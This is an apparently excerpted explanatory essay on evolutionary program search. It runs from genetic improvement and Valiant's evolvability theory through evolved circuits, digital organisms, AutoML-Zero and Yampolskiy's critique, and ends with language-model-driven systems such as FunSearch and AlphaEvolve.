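Genetic improvement uses evolutionary search to make an existing program faster or less faulty. The computer scientist Wolfgang Banzhaf, quoted in *Genetic improvement* by Brownlee, Haraldsson and Woodward (2020), describes it as genetic programming that starts with a nearly complete program.

Random changes to a program can work very well. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) mentions a search that found code 70 times faster, on average, for Bowtie2, a widely used DNA sequencing program. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) give a better idea of the success rate, using the Java video library JCodec. They first sampled random statement edits without any selection. Of 967 that changed the code, 227 compiled and 91 passed the tests. They then searched for faster versions,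 and 71 of 990 statement edits led to an improvement. The best improvement saved 508 milliseconds, more than any they found with edits from a language model.

A success rate of 7% is hard to reconcile with the idea that random changes only break programs. But running time is unusually easy to improve through selection, because it can fall a little at a time and the original program already works. People also wrote both the program and the tests. These results are good evidence that selection can refine and repair existing software. They are much weaker evidence that it could produce a program with a new ability, let alone a general intelligence, because a partly developed ability may score no better than none.

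### Better mutations and better encodings

If the available mutations seldom produce useful programs, people can change the mutations. Leitl proposed doing this by evolving the mutation function itself. Gingell described the idea as changing a graph in which each program is a point and each mutation links two points. New mutation rules bring some programs closer together and move others farther apart, so a program that was a local optimum may then have a better neighbour.

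Another option is to keep the mutations and change how the computer interprets what they alter. Gingell's example of one gene controlling both legs works this way. For software, he compared C and Ada, two programming languages in which people can write equivalent programs. Ada has stricter rules about types, which determine what kinds of data can go where. These rules exclude more nonsense, so a program that follows them is more likely to do something meaningful.

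Java also has strict types, and roughly three quarters of the random statement edits to JCodec never compiled. This saves time, because programs that the compiler rejects don't need testing. But 136 of the 227 edits that did compile still failed the tests. Type rules remove many bad programs, but they don't indicate which of the remaining ones are closer to the goal.

Ideally, a small edit would have a small effect on what the program does. Some encodings come fairly close. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) evolved short programs that compute logical functions, and reports that 73.8% of random changes to an instruction had no effect and most of the others had a small one. *ELMER* (2026) compares two encodings of trading rules. The correlation between the size of an edit and the size of its effect was 0.88 when the search edited a rule's description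 in English, and 0.44 when it edited the syntax tree. The English version relies on a language model, though, so much of the improvement comes from what the model learned from people.

### What selection can learn from a score

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what evolution can achieve if mutation is as clever as anyone likes. In the model that Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, sets out, an organism or program faces $n$ conditions, each of which may or may not hold, and has to answer yes or no. An ideal function $f$ gives the best answer in every situation. The performance of a candidate $r$ is

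$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r, D) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x)$$

where yes counts as $+1$, no counts as $-1$, and $D(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs. A candidate that always agrees with the ideal scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0 on average. Each generation, mutation offers a limited number of variants. Selection takes one that is detectably better or, if there are none, one that is about as good.

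Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets within a small error $\varepsilon$ of any target in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only polynomially. The number of variants, test cases and generations can grow like some fixed power of $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but can't double with every extra condition.

Valiant proved that rules requiring every condition in a set to hold are evolvable when all situations are equally common. Suppose the right answer is yes only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold. A candidate that checks only condition 1 is right 75% of the time, so it gets partial credit, and adding condition 4 makes it perfect. The mutations only have to add, remove or swap a condition, and the number of generations grows roughly as $n \log(n/\varepsilon)$.

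Evolution can't find parity rules, in which the answer is yes if an odd number of the conditions in a particular set hold. A candidate that uses any other set, even one that differs by a single condition, agrees with the ideal exactly half the time and scores 0. With 50 conditions there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible sets, and only the right one scores above 0. A better mutation rule can't fix this, because Valiant's result covers every rule that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, as long as only the overall score guides the search. Yet parity is easy for a learner who can look at individual cases. Each case gives an equation about which conditions are in the set, and a little over 50 random cases are usually enough to solve for it. A programmer has a similar advantage when a test fails, because they can see which input caused the failure and follow it through the code.

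Valiant's positive results also need caution, because polynomial growth can still be enormous. His proof for the "all of these" rules allows on the order of $(n/\varepsilon)^6$ test cases, which for 50 conditions and an error of 0.05 is a billion billion. That number is enough to guarantee success, but far fewer may be enough in practice. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) ran the model with 1,000 test cases per generation. The rules Valiant had proved evolvable did evolve, but parity did not. Performance fell sharply for some problems with about ten conditions, and neutral mutations were essential for making progress when no available mutation improved performance.

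A high score can also be misleading. If the right answer is yes only when 20 conditions all hold, then in random situations it is yes about once in a million cases. A program that always answers no would score almost perfectly without having learned anything about when to say yes.

Feldman (2010) extended the theory in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, which found new evolutionary algorithms within the model and concluded that evolvability is more versatile than people had reason to suspect. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned by asking only how well guesses correlate with the target.

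To explain how complex life could arise despite these limits, Valiant suggested that evolution works in stages, each with a target simple enough to evolve, and that the results of one stage become building blocks for the next. Circuits of any complexity can arise this way if every layer is useful by itself. In nature, the environment and the results of earlier stages happen to provide suitable targets, but in a computer somebody has to choose them or find a process that will. Clune ran into a similar problem with training environments.

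### Modules, specifications and readable code

Valiant also thought that a process with these limits would have to build organisms out of many small modules. Software engineers use modules too, and give each one an interface that defines how other parts of the program can use it. This lets a programmer change the code inside a module without rereading the rest of the program.

Modules can also restore partial credit. Suppose the program with 10,000 possible edits consists of three equal modules, and each needs one of the three edits. If each module has its own tests, the search can repair the modules one at a time, which takes about 10,000 tries altogether instead of 167 billion. But somebody first has to decide what the modules are and what each should do, which is a large part of designing the program.

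Evolved programs usually lack this structure. Selection doesn't reward a clean boundary between two parts unless it improves the score, and a tangled shortcut may score just as well. An evolved program also has no description of what it's supposed to do apart from the tests, so selection can discard anything the tests don't check. Schulte's sorting program lost the spacing of its output this way, which hardly matters, but a banking program could lose a security check if no test tries to break in. A person reading the code might notice the missing check, but evolved code is often hard to read, and nobody can explain why each line is there.

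*Software Entropy* (2026) points to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method, including testing, can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour is harmless on all inputs. This also applies to hand-written programs, but engineers can deliberately write a particular program so that they can prove things about it, whereas evolution has no inherent tendency to produce such programs.

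Defenders of evolution can reply that large hand-written systems are much less orderly than this. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM), Edward Lee argues that much modern software is a mixture of design and evolution. An elevator controller may do only what its engineer planned, but programmers build most large systems by copying, combining and altering older parts, and the versions that fail disappear. Lee borrows a remark about fishing boats in Brittany, which are all copied from other boats that didn't sink.

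This is a fair description of how software develops, but it gives Leitl's argument little support. People make most of the changes Lee describes, and make them for a reason, so the process is closer to what Turing's experimenter does than to blind mutation.

Trained neural networks are a bigger problem for the engineering argument. Nobody can read a network's billions of weights the way they can read ordinary code, and developers can't specify in advance everything the network should do. Networks are as bad as evolved programs by these standards, yet developers use them because they work. The lack of modules and readable code is a good reason to distrust an evolved superintelligence, but it's weaker evidence that nobody will build one.

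### Lanier and Kurzweil

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had little faith in either method. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked the expectation that faster computers would soon produce superhuman machines, and a subscriber posted the essay to the Extropians list for others to criticise, under the heading *Lanier's losing his edge?*

Lanier complained that human programmers' work hadn't improved nearly as fast as the hardware. He wrote that software "breaks before it bends", and that the larger a program gets, the more its old code dominates it. His new laptop was far faster in every respect than the one he had ten years earlier, but it had to run overnight to index its files, which had taken the old one an hour.

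Lanier didn't expect evolution to help. He thought it was "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing", since it had produced marvellous feet, fins and claws but not the wheel. More than a decade of work on evolving software had produced some impressive isolated results but hadn't made software better in general. Natural evolution was also very slow, and he suspected a trade-off between how fast things can change and how much, because he knew of no example that could do both. Germs, for example, quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

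The measurements by Schulte and colleagues count against the claim about brittleness, at least for single edits. Lanier later extended the claim in *The Gory Antigora* (2006), calling software the only structure of information that behaves this way. The programmer Eric Raymond answered in *Reply to Lanier* (2006) that biology is brittle too, pointing to the effects of a single mutation in a fruit fly's homeobox genes, which help lay out its body. Large neural networks have since provided a counterexample to Lanier's trade-off. In a matter of months, training turns a network that produces gibberish into one that can translate languages and write programs, by changing only its weights.

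The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's main targets, replied the following summer. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. These programs show what careful engineering can do, though they don't need general intelligence. Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year. At those rates, after 25 years programmers would be 18 times as productive, but a dollar would buy more than 30 million times as much computing power. Kurzweil therefore conceded much of Lanier's complaint.

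The two men mostly agreed about evolution. Kurzweil didn't think anyone would set up a huge genetic algorithm and wait for human-level intelligence, and he accepted that such a search would get stuck in local optima. He answered the criticism that evolution never produced the wheel by pointing out that it produced a species that makes wheels. He also thought that evolution speeds up, because each stage supplies better methods for the next.

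Kurzweil's own plan was to work out how the brain's several hundred regions function and copy their methods, which he expected to give machines the software of human intelligence by around 2030. He also recommended self-organising methods, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, because they can make a system more complex without making it as brittle as hand-written logic. Neural networks have since advanced much further than he suggested there, without a finished map of the brain.

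## What evolutionary search built before language models

The best evolved designs of the 1990s were electronic circuits, not software. John Koza's group at Stanford produced many of them with genetic programming. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results, from his group and others, that he considered as good as human work.

The group evolved programs that built circuits, rather than the circuits themselves. Each program started from a very simple circuit, often a single wire, and added components and connections. A simulator then scored the resulting circuit by testing it against a specification. One run looked for a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the random first generation had a single useful component, a capacitor that diverted part of the signal to ground. This filtered the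 signal a little, so selection could improve on it. The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and it infringed a patent from 1917.

A result had to meet only one of Koza's eight criteria to count as "human-competitive". Matching a previously patented invention was enough, even if engineers had known about it for eighty years. Performing competitively in a contest was also enough, so the list includes a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones at RoboCup 1998. But the evolved designs usually differed from the patented ones. Koza describes how genetic programming produced designs that did the same jobs as six patented circuits and six patented lens systems. Only one evolved design in each set infringed the patent.

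Between 1987 and 2002 the group used five computer systems, the last 13,900 times as fast as the first. The last had 1,000 Pentium II processors, and a typical run took three or four days. A run of 28.8 days produced two new inventions for controllers, devices that keep a machine at a set speed or temperature. The group received a patent for them.

Koza thought this history showed that genetic programming could turn cheaper computing into better results. His group had gone from toy problems to old patents, then recent patents, then inventions of its own. He predicted that an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes a decade later and less than a minute a decade after that. The same figures also support a more pessimistic view, because each step took roughly ten times as much computation as the one before, and five such steps had led only to a better controller. Most of the computing time went to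 simulating candidates, so evolving anything harder to test than a circuit would take more computing time per candidate.

Koza recommended the method for problems where "humans have no idea how to program a solution" but the objective is clear, and where good simulators can measure performance. General intelligence met the first condition in 1998, since nobody knew how to program it, but researchers had neither a clear objective nor a simulator for it.

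At a public debate at Stanford in April 2000, Koza and John Holland were sceptical of rapid progress towards machine minds, unlike Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Koza reportedly said that when he tried to evolve programs for tiny parts of human perception, each perhaps equal to a second of brain activity, he needed about $10^{15}$ operations. That figure is less discouraging than it sounds, because copying a program once it has evolved takes almost no effort. Holland thought people understood intelligence too poorly to get far without better theory. Koza and Holland were among the people who had done most to develop evolutionary search, yet they expected much less from it than Leitl did.

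### Circuits evolved on real chips

Leitl's own evidence came from circuits evolved on physical chips instead of in simulators. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Telling the two tones apart is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. The circuit could use only 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' cycles last about 100,000 times longer. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Each generation had 50 strings, and each copied string received an average of 2.7 mutations. The computer loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second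 tones, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two pitches. Testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, which was most of the experiment's duration.

The score needed careful design. Thompson first tried a score based only on whether the output counted as a digital 1 or 0, which failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to adjust the later score so that a wire straight from the input to the output would earn nothing, because otherwise the search got stuck on this useless solution.

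The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 the circuit worked perfectly. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

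Engineers normally forbid such effects. They divide a system into parts and limit how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't do the calculations needed to design it. Selection doesn't need those calculations, so it can use whatever the silicon happens to do. This is the best support for Leitl's claim that evolved circuits can be far more compact than human ones. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

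The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures the laboratory had gone through during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened all the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. That might well have worked, but someone would have to think of every condition that matters and include it in the test.

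In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a similar experiment with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal repeating steadily 25,000 times a second. Random arrangements of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. They used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each test lasted.

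How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* embellishes the experiment. In its version, the result is a reliable sine wave that comes entirely from other computers, and the lesson is that people will probably need an evolutionary algorithm to build a superintelligence. In the actual experiment, the radio circuits had a weak output whose frequency jumped about, and half the runs produced real oscillators. The radio is a good example of evolution using something the experimenter hadn't thought of, but also of a test that was too short.

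The real oscillators were fragile too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell couldn't work out exactly how the circuits functioned, and simulated versions didn't oscillate.

### CAM-Brain

Hugo de Garis planned an artificial brain of 64,000 evolved modules, but he originally intended it to be much bigger. In *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, Broderick (1997) told the Extropians list that de Garis had promised a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The machine his partners delivered could hold 75 million.

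de Garis and Korkin (2001), in *Using Evolvable Hardware Techniques to Build a 75 Million Neuron Artificial Brain*, explain how it worked. A module was a cube of about 14,000 simple cells, and a string of bits determined where neurons sat in the cube and how their connections grew. The score measured how closely the module's output followed a target curve. For each module, the machine's 72 FPGAs grew and tested tens of thousands of candidates and kept the best.

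Even single modules were limited. In simulation, one followed its target curve fairly well for a while and then drifted away. De Garis and Korkin planned to get around this by having different modules produce successive parts of the curve, which meant designing more modules and more connections between them.

People had to do this design work. de Garis and Korkin assumed that an engineer would need 30 minutes to decide what a module should do and how to score it. For 64,000 modules, that comes to 32,000 hours of human work, nearly 1,800 times the roughly 18 hours needed to evolve the circuits. They estimated that a brain with a million modules would need about 250 engineers. Leitl had hoped that evolving hardware would remove the human bottleneck, but it would have remained in the largest project of this kind because people had to write the specifications.

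The project ended before anyone could find out whether the modules would work together. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines and went bankrupt in 2001. He wrote that CAM-Brain "died prematurely" in an account posted to the Extropians list in 2002 as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The bankruptcy is little evidence about the method itself, but it meant that the project never produced the brain-sized evolved system it had planned.

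### Digital organisms

All these experiments had a target. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray tried doing without one in Tierra, a simulated computer he built with no written fitness function. He wrote a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing but copy itself, and let its descendants fill the memory. Random errors supplied the mutations. Programs that copied themselves quickly left more descendants, and the system deleted old ones when space ran out.

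Tierra soon contained programs of about 45 instructions that couldn't copy themselves on their own, so they ran their neighbours' copying code. Ray called them parasites, and some of the longer programs then evolved resistance to them. Christoph Adami, a physicist quoted in *Digital Evolution*, called Tierra "a proof of concept" that computer programs can evolve. It was weaker evidence that they can become intelligent, because selection in Tierra favoured fast copying, and a program can often copy itself faster by getting shorter.

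Adami's group at Caltech developed Avida to run controlled experiments of this kind. Early versions had bugs, and after an overnight run the group would find that evolution had taken a strange path because of one.

In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. They started with programs that could only copy themselves. Any program that could perform one of nine logical operations on strings of bits received more processing time. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, which compares two strings and marks the positions where they match, multiplied it by 32. Out of 50 populations of 3,600 programs, 23 evolved the hardest operation. When the researchers repeated the experiment but rewarded only the hardest operation, none of 50 populations evolved it.

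The final mutation often looked like a sudden leap, but it relied on machinery that had evolved for easier operations. Some of the earlier steps were harmful when they happened. This is good evidence that blind variation can assemble something complex if simpler versions are useful along the way. The result also depended heavily on the experimenters, who chose the eight easier operations and how much to reward each. A programmer can write the hardest operation in one line in most programming languages.

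The discussion published with *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* includes a related complaint from biologists that definitions of fitness in such experiments are "usually biologically meaningless", since the programs compete for memory or at arithmetic. The engineering paper *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* is favourable to digital organisms but says that evolutionary algorithms in general tend to produce solutions of limited complexity.

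### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google took on the much more ambitious task of using evolution to invent machine learning. They began with empty programs, each with three parts to set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. The list had no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning.

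A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, replace a whole part of the program with random instructions, or change what an instruction acted on. To score a program, the system trained it to distinguish two kinds of image, such as tiny photographs of two types of object, and then tested it on new images. The main experiments used 10,000 processes for five days. Each processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the system skipped programs that behaved identically to ones it had already tested. At that rate, one run could cover roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs.

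The best-known result came from an easier version of the task. Real and colleagues used a small neural network to generate the data, allowed only the operations that such a network needs, and fixed the length of the programs. When they gave evolution a single task, it found the network's formula and wrote the correct weights into the program. With 100 tasks that had different weights, memorising the weights no longer worked, and evolution found a 14-instruction program that learns them by backpropagation. Random search found no solution to tasks of this type.

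In the main experiments, without these hints, the evolved programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 runs. On full-sized images, the best one was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler standard method. Real and colleagues had given the hand-designed methods an equal amount of computation for tuning. The evolved program computed the gradient correctly, scaled it to a standard length, and added up its weights during training, all of which resemble techniques that researchers had already developed.

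Evolution also adapted its methods to the task. In 8 of 30 runs with 80 training examples, it added random noise to the network's signals, which helps prevent a network from memorising its data. This never happened with 800 examples. When training time was short, it reduced the size of the learning steps in all 30 runs as training went on.

This is probably the strongest result from evolutionary search before language models, because nobody gave the system a learning method. But the method it found was gradient descent, which people had already used to train networks for decades. The two-layer network it beat was also a weak baseline. The best image classifiers of the time relied on convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image, and the evolved programs could not express it. They also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network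 separately.

Real and colleagues suggested adding loops and function calls, which would let evolution reach deeper networks. They noted that better-designed search spaces had cut the computation needed for another kind of automated search by a factor of hundreds in two years. They're probably right that this would help, but people would again be supplying part of the answer. People also had to clean up the evolved code extensively before anyone could understand it. Some of its numbers only happened to suit the original tasks, so the researchers had to find and replace them by hand before using the program elsewhere.

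### Yampolskiy's review

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concluded in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) that nobody had ever evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He wrote the paper after announcing on social media, as an April Fools' joke in 2016, that Google was laying off programmers because software would now evolve by itself. He had looked for an explanation of why this was only a joke and couldn't find one.

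One of Yampolskiy's examples is an "AI Programmer" that a group had announced could generate complete software. It took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" followed by some random characters, and about six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". An earlier review by John Woodward and Ruibin Bai had found no evolved program with loops nested more than two deep. Yampolskiy described the celebrated human-competitive results as optimizations, not cases of a computer engineering new software by itself.

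That description fits the software results, but it understates the circuit results. An optimizer in the usual sense adjusts the values in a design that somebody else has drawn. Koza's runs also determined which components to use and how to connect them, which an engineer doing the same work would call design.

Yampolskiy then considered ten possible explanations. He quickly dismissed the idea that thousands of researchers had programmed evolution incorrectly. No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop running, but a time limit deals with that. Tests can't prove that an evolved program is correct, but hardly any human-written software has been proven correct either.

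He took the problem of the fitness function more seriously. A score that covers everything an operating system should do might be as complicated as the operating system itself. He replied that human programmers face the same difficulty and still succeed. But programmers can read a vague request, guess what the customer meant and ask questions, while selection acts only on what the tests measure.

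Yampolskiy also considered whether software might be the wrong material for evolution, because no path of small improvements leads to a useful program. He thought this would cast doubt on the accepted explanation of how species arose, since animals are solutions to problems too. That doesn't follow, because genomes may be much easier to improve by small changes than programs are, as Leitl believed. Yampolskiy rejected another possible explanation, that simulated environments are too simple, on the ground that online worlds such as Second Life are more complex than the early Earth. This is hard to believe, because the early Earth had real chemistry.

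His main explanation was a shortage of computing power, and he compared evolution with neural networks, which also disappointed people for decades until computers were fast enough. But his conclusion adds a different reason: the space of working programs is very large, and there is no gradual path from one program to another. If computing power is the only obstacle to evolving a superintelligence, waiting for faster computers will solve the problem. But if useful programs are isolated from one another, the number of trials needed can multiply with every extra part that has to be right, and faster computers will never be enough.

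Some people in the field had already conceded much of this. When the genetic programming community surveyed its members in 2013, they complained of toy problems that were "often worse than meaningless", and one wanted to throw out irrelevant problems that were at least 20 years old. Koza had written in 1994 that anyone who had debugged a program would be understandably sceptical that evolution could write one. Kannappan and colleagues were more positive. In 2015 they analysed a decade of winners of the field's prize for human-competitive results and saw a growing number of hard practical problems on which evolution competes with inventive people. In an online discussion also called *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a reader answered that experiments with Avida do produce complexity when the scoring resembles what organisms meet in nature. That's true, but Avida evolved logical operations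 on bits, which are far simpler than an operating system.

Yampolskiy challenged researchers to prove him wrong by evolving non-trivial software from scratch. Less than two years later, AutoML-Zero came closer than anything before it. Whether it passed depends on whether his one-hour threshold includes the time needed to work out the algorithm. A programmer who knows backpropagation can write the 14 instructions it evolved in a few minutes, but one who has never heard of it would probably need far more than an hour.

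He still thought that using evolution to find the structure and weights of neural networks was "a strong possibility" for reaching general AI. He didn't expect genetic programming to lead to AI, but he thought a sufficiently capable AI could judge candidate programs well enough to make genetic programming work.

### Small successes and Leitl's hope

Leitl's premise, that evolution can beat human designers on small tasks, holds up fairly well. Thompson's circuit and Koza's controllers are good examples. In both cases a computer could score a candidate in seconds or minutes, the first random candidates already scored a little, and the user didn't need to understand the solution. Evolution did best where human engineers have to simplify, as in circuits whose parts all affect each other.

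His hope that this would scale has held up much less well. In the 1990s, Thompson's experiment tested about 250,000 candidates to set 1,800 bits. In 2020, a single AutoML-Zero run could test at least 30 million times as many, and the best-known program it produced was 14 instructions long. The two tasks are very different, so this comparison doesn't measure how well evolutionary search scales, but people would expect a larger result from a method that only needed bigger computers.

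Leitl attributed the early failures to populations that were too small, runs that were too short and mutation functions that experimenters fixed in advance. Real and colleagues largely removed the first two problems by keeping millions of programs in memory at once and running trillions of trials. They still used a short, hand-written list of mutations, so their results don't rule out his third explanation. None of these projects first evolved a general-purpose mutation function, as he had proposed, so their results are stronger evidence against his optimism than against his plan.

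By then genetic programming had made some progress on ordinary code. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector collected 29 exercises from introductory programming courses, such as counting the vowels in a sentence, and their system solved 22 of them. This is a respectable result for a method that starts with random code, but after more than twenty years of work the method was only at about the level of a first-year course.

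In 2021 Dominik Sobania, Martin Briesch and Franz Rothlauf compared GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant built on a language model, with the published results of genetic programming on exercises like these. The two solved a similar share of the problems. But genetic programming needed many worked examples for each problem, while Copilot needed only a description in English. Genetic programming also took much longer and often produced bloated code that was hard to read.

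## Evolution with a language model writing the changes

During an argument on the Extropians list in May 2000 over whether to evolve a mind or design one, a subscriber named Billy Brown suggested putting evolution inside a designed AI. Hal Finney had asked what the built-in sense for code in Yudkowsky's planned AI would do. Brown answered that an AI without one would program much as people do, by thinking consciously about every step, and that specialised software could gradually replace those habits. He expected Leitl to object, so he added that a complete version should include "a pretty elaborate GA [genetic algorithm] system for evolving software components" and a fairly automatic way to turn specifications into fitness functions. He thought it would be even better to have a library of different evolutionary systems, with another system above them that gives more running time to whichever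 has done best on each kind of problem.

In Brown's scheme, evolution only has to produce pieces of code that the mind can use, not the mind itself. Most systems built since then reverse this arrangement, with the evolutionary algorithm on the outside and a trained language model inside it writing the mutations. Some also have a version of Brown's top layer. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run, and ShinkaEvolve, which divides its requests among several language models.

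### The loop, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user must supply a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Special comments mark the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The system then repeats the following steps, with many copies of the loop running at once.

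1. It picks a parent from a database of programs it has already scored, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations, advice or whole scientific papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which quotes the passages to replace and gives the new code for each.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which produces a child program.
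5. The evaluation function scores the child. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs don't take up much computing time.
6. Promising children go into the database with their scores, and can become parents themselves.

The database has to keep some variety as well as the programs that score best. AlphaEvolve's database uses two older ideas from evolutionary computation to do this. It keeps several populations on separate "islands", and it keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if some kinds score worse than others.

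Novikov and colleagues illustrate a single mutation with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the program and its accuracy, 86.2%. In one edit, the model doubles the number of blocks of layers from three to six and replaces the training method with a variant that discourages very large weights. The model's output includes a reason for each change, the first being that three blocks are too few.

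### What the language model changes

Fewer than one in ten random edits to the video library JCodec passed its tests. Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model ten more tries at each of 36 prompts that had led to a new best program during evolutionary runs. For the typical prompt, all ten replies were programs that ran and were accepted by the evaluator. The comparison favors the model because these prompts had already worked once, but the difference is still very large.

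A language model can also make several changes that only work together. In the earlier example of a repair that needs three edits at once, a model that recognises the fault can write all three in one reply. AlphaEvolve's prompts include an instruction to keep changes consistent, so that an edit that refers to a new setting also creates it.

The model can also learn more from a failed program than its score. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include what a program printed when it ran, so the model can work out what went wrong, as a programmer would. Valiant's proof that evolution can't find parity rules doesn't cover this kind of search, because it assumes that only an overall score guides evolution.

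However, each mutation costs much more. AutoML-Zero could test thousands of programs a second on one processor core. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) got 25 to 40 generations per dollar from ShinkaEvolve. A search limited to a few hundred mutations needs nearly all of them to be sensible.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The idea predates AlphaEvolve by a few years. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits a system called Evolution through Large Models with using code-trained language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement of the later system, describes FunSearch's work as the first demonstration that language models can help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

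FunSearch evolved one Python function at a time, up to 10 or 20 lines long. A run used millions of samples from a small language model, so each candidate had to be quick to test. Larger models didn't help. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and spend hours testing a candidate. It needs only thousands of samples, and it does better with stronger models. The number of samples needed fell about a thousandfold in two years, probably in large part because the mutations got better.

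AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The ordinary way of multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2 by 2 matrices that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. (Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices.) The 2% reduction compounds with each level of recursion, so applying the method at all six levels of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

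AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard gradient-descent program that people had written. Over 15 mutations, it added random noise to the search, changed the starting values and introduced a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values. Gradient descent had produced the language model that proposed these changes, and the improved program also used gradient descent to find the method. Selection determined which versions of the program later changes built on. People, training and evolution all contributed, so it would be hard to say that any one of them invented the method.

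Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, where the previous record was 592.

### Savings inside Google and later uses

Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each incoming job. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, the processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule that scores each machine by

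$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use and $m$ is the share of its free memory. A machine on which the job would use half of each scores −3. One on which it would use 90% of the processors and 10% of the memory scores about −10, so the job goes to the first machine. Google says the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average.

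Google preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug it. Evolved code used to be hard to read, but a language model is trained on code that people wrote for one another, so its mutations tend to look like that code.

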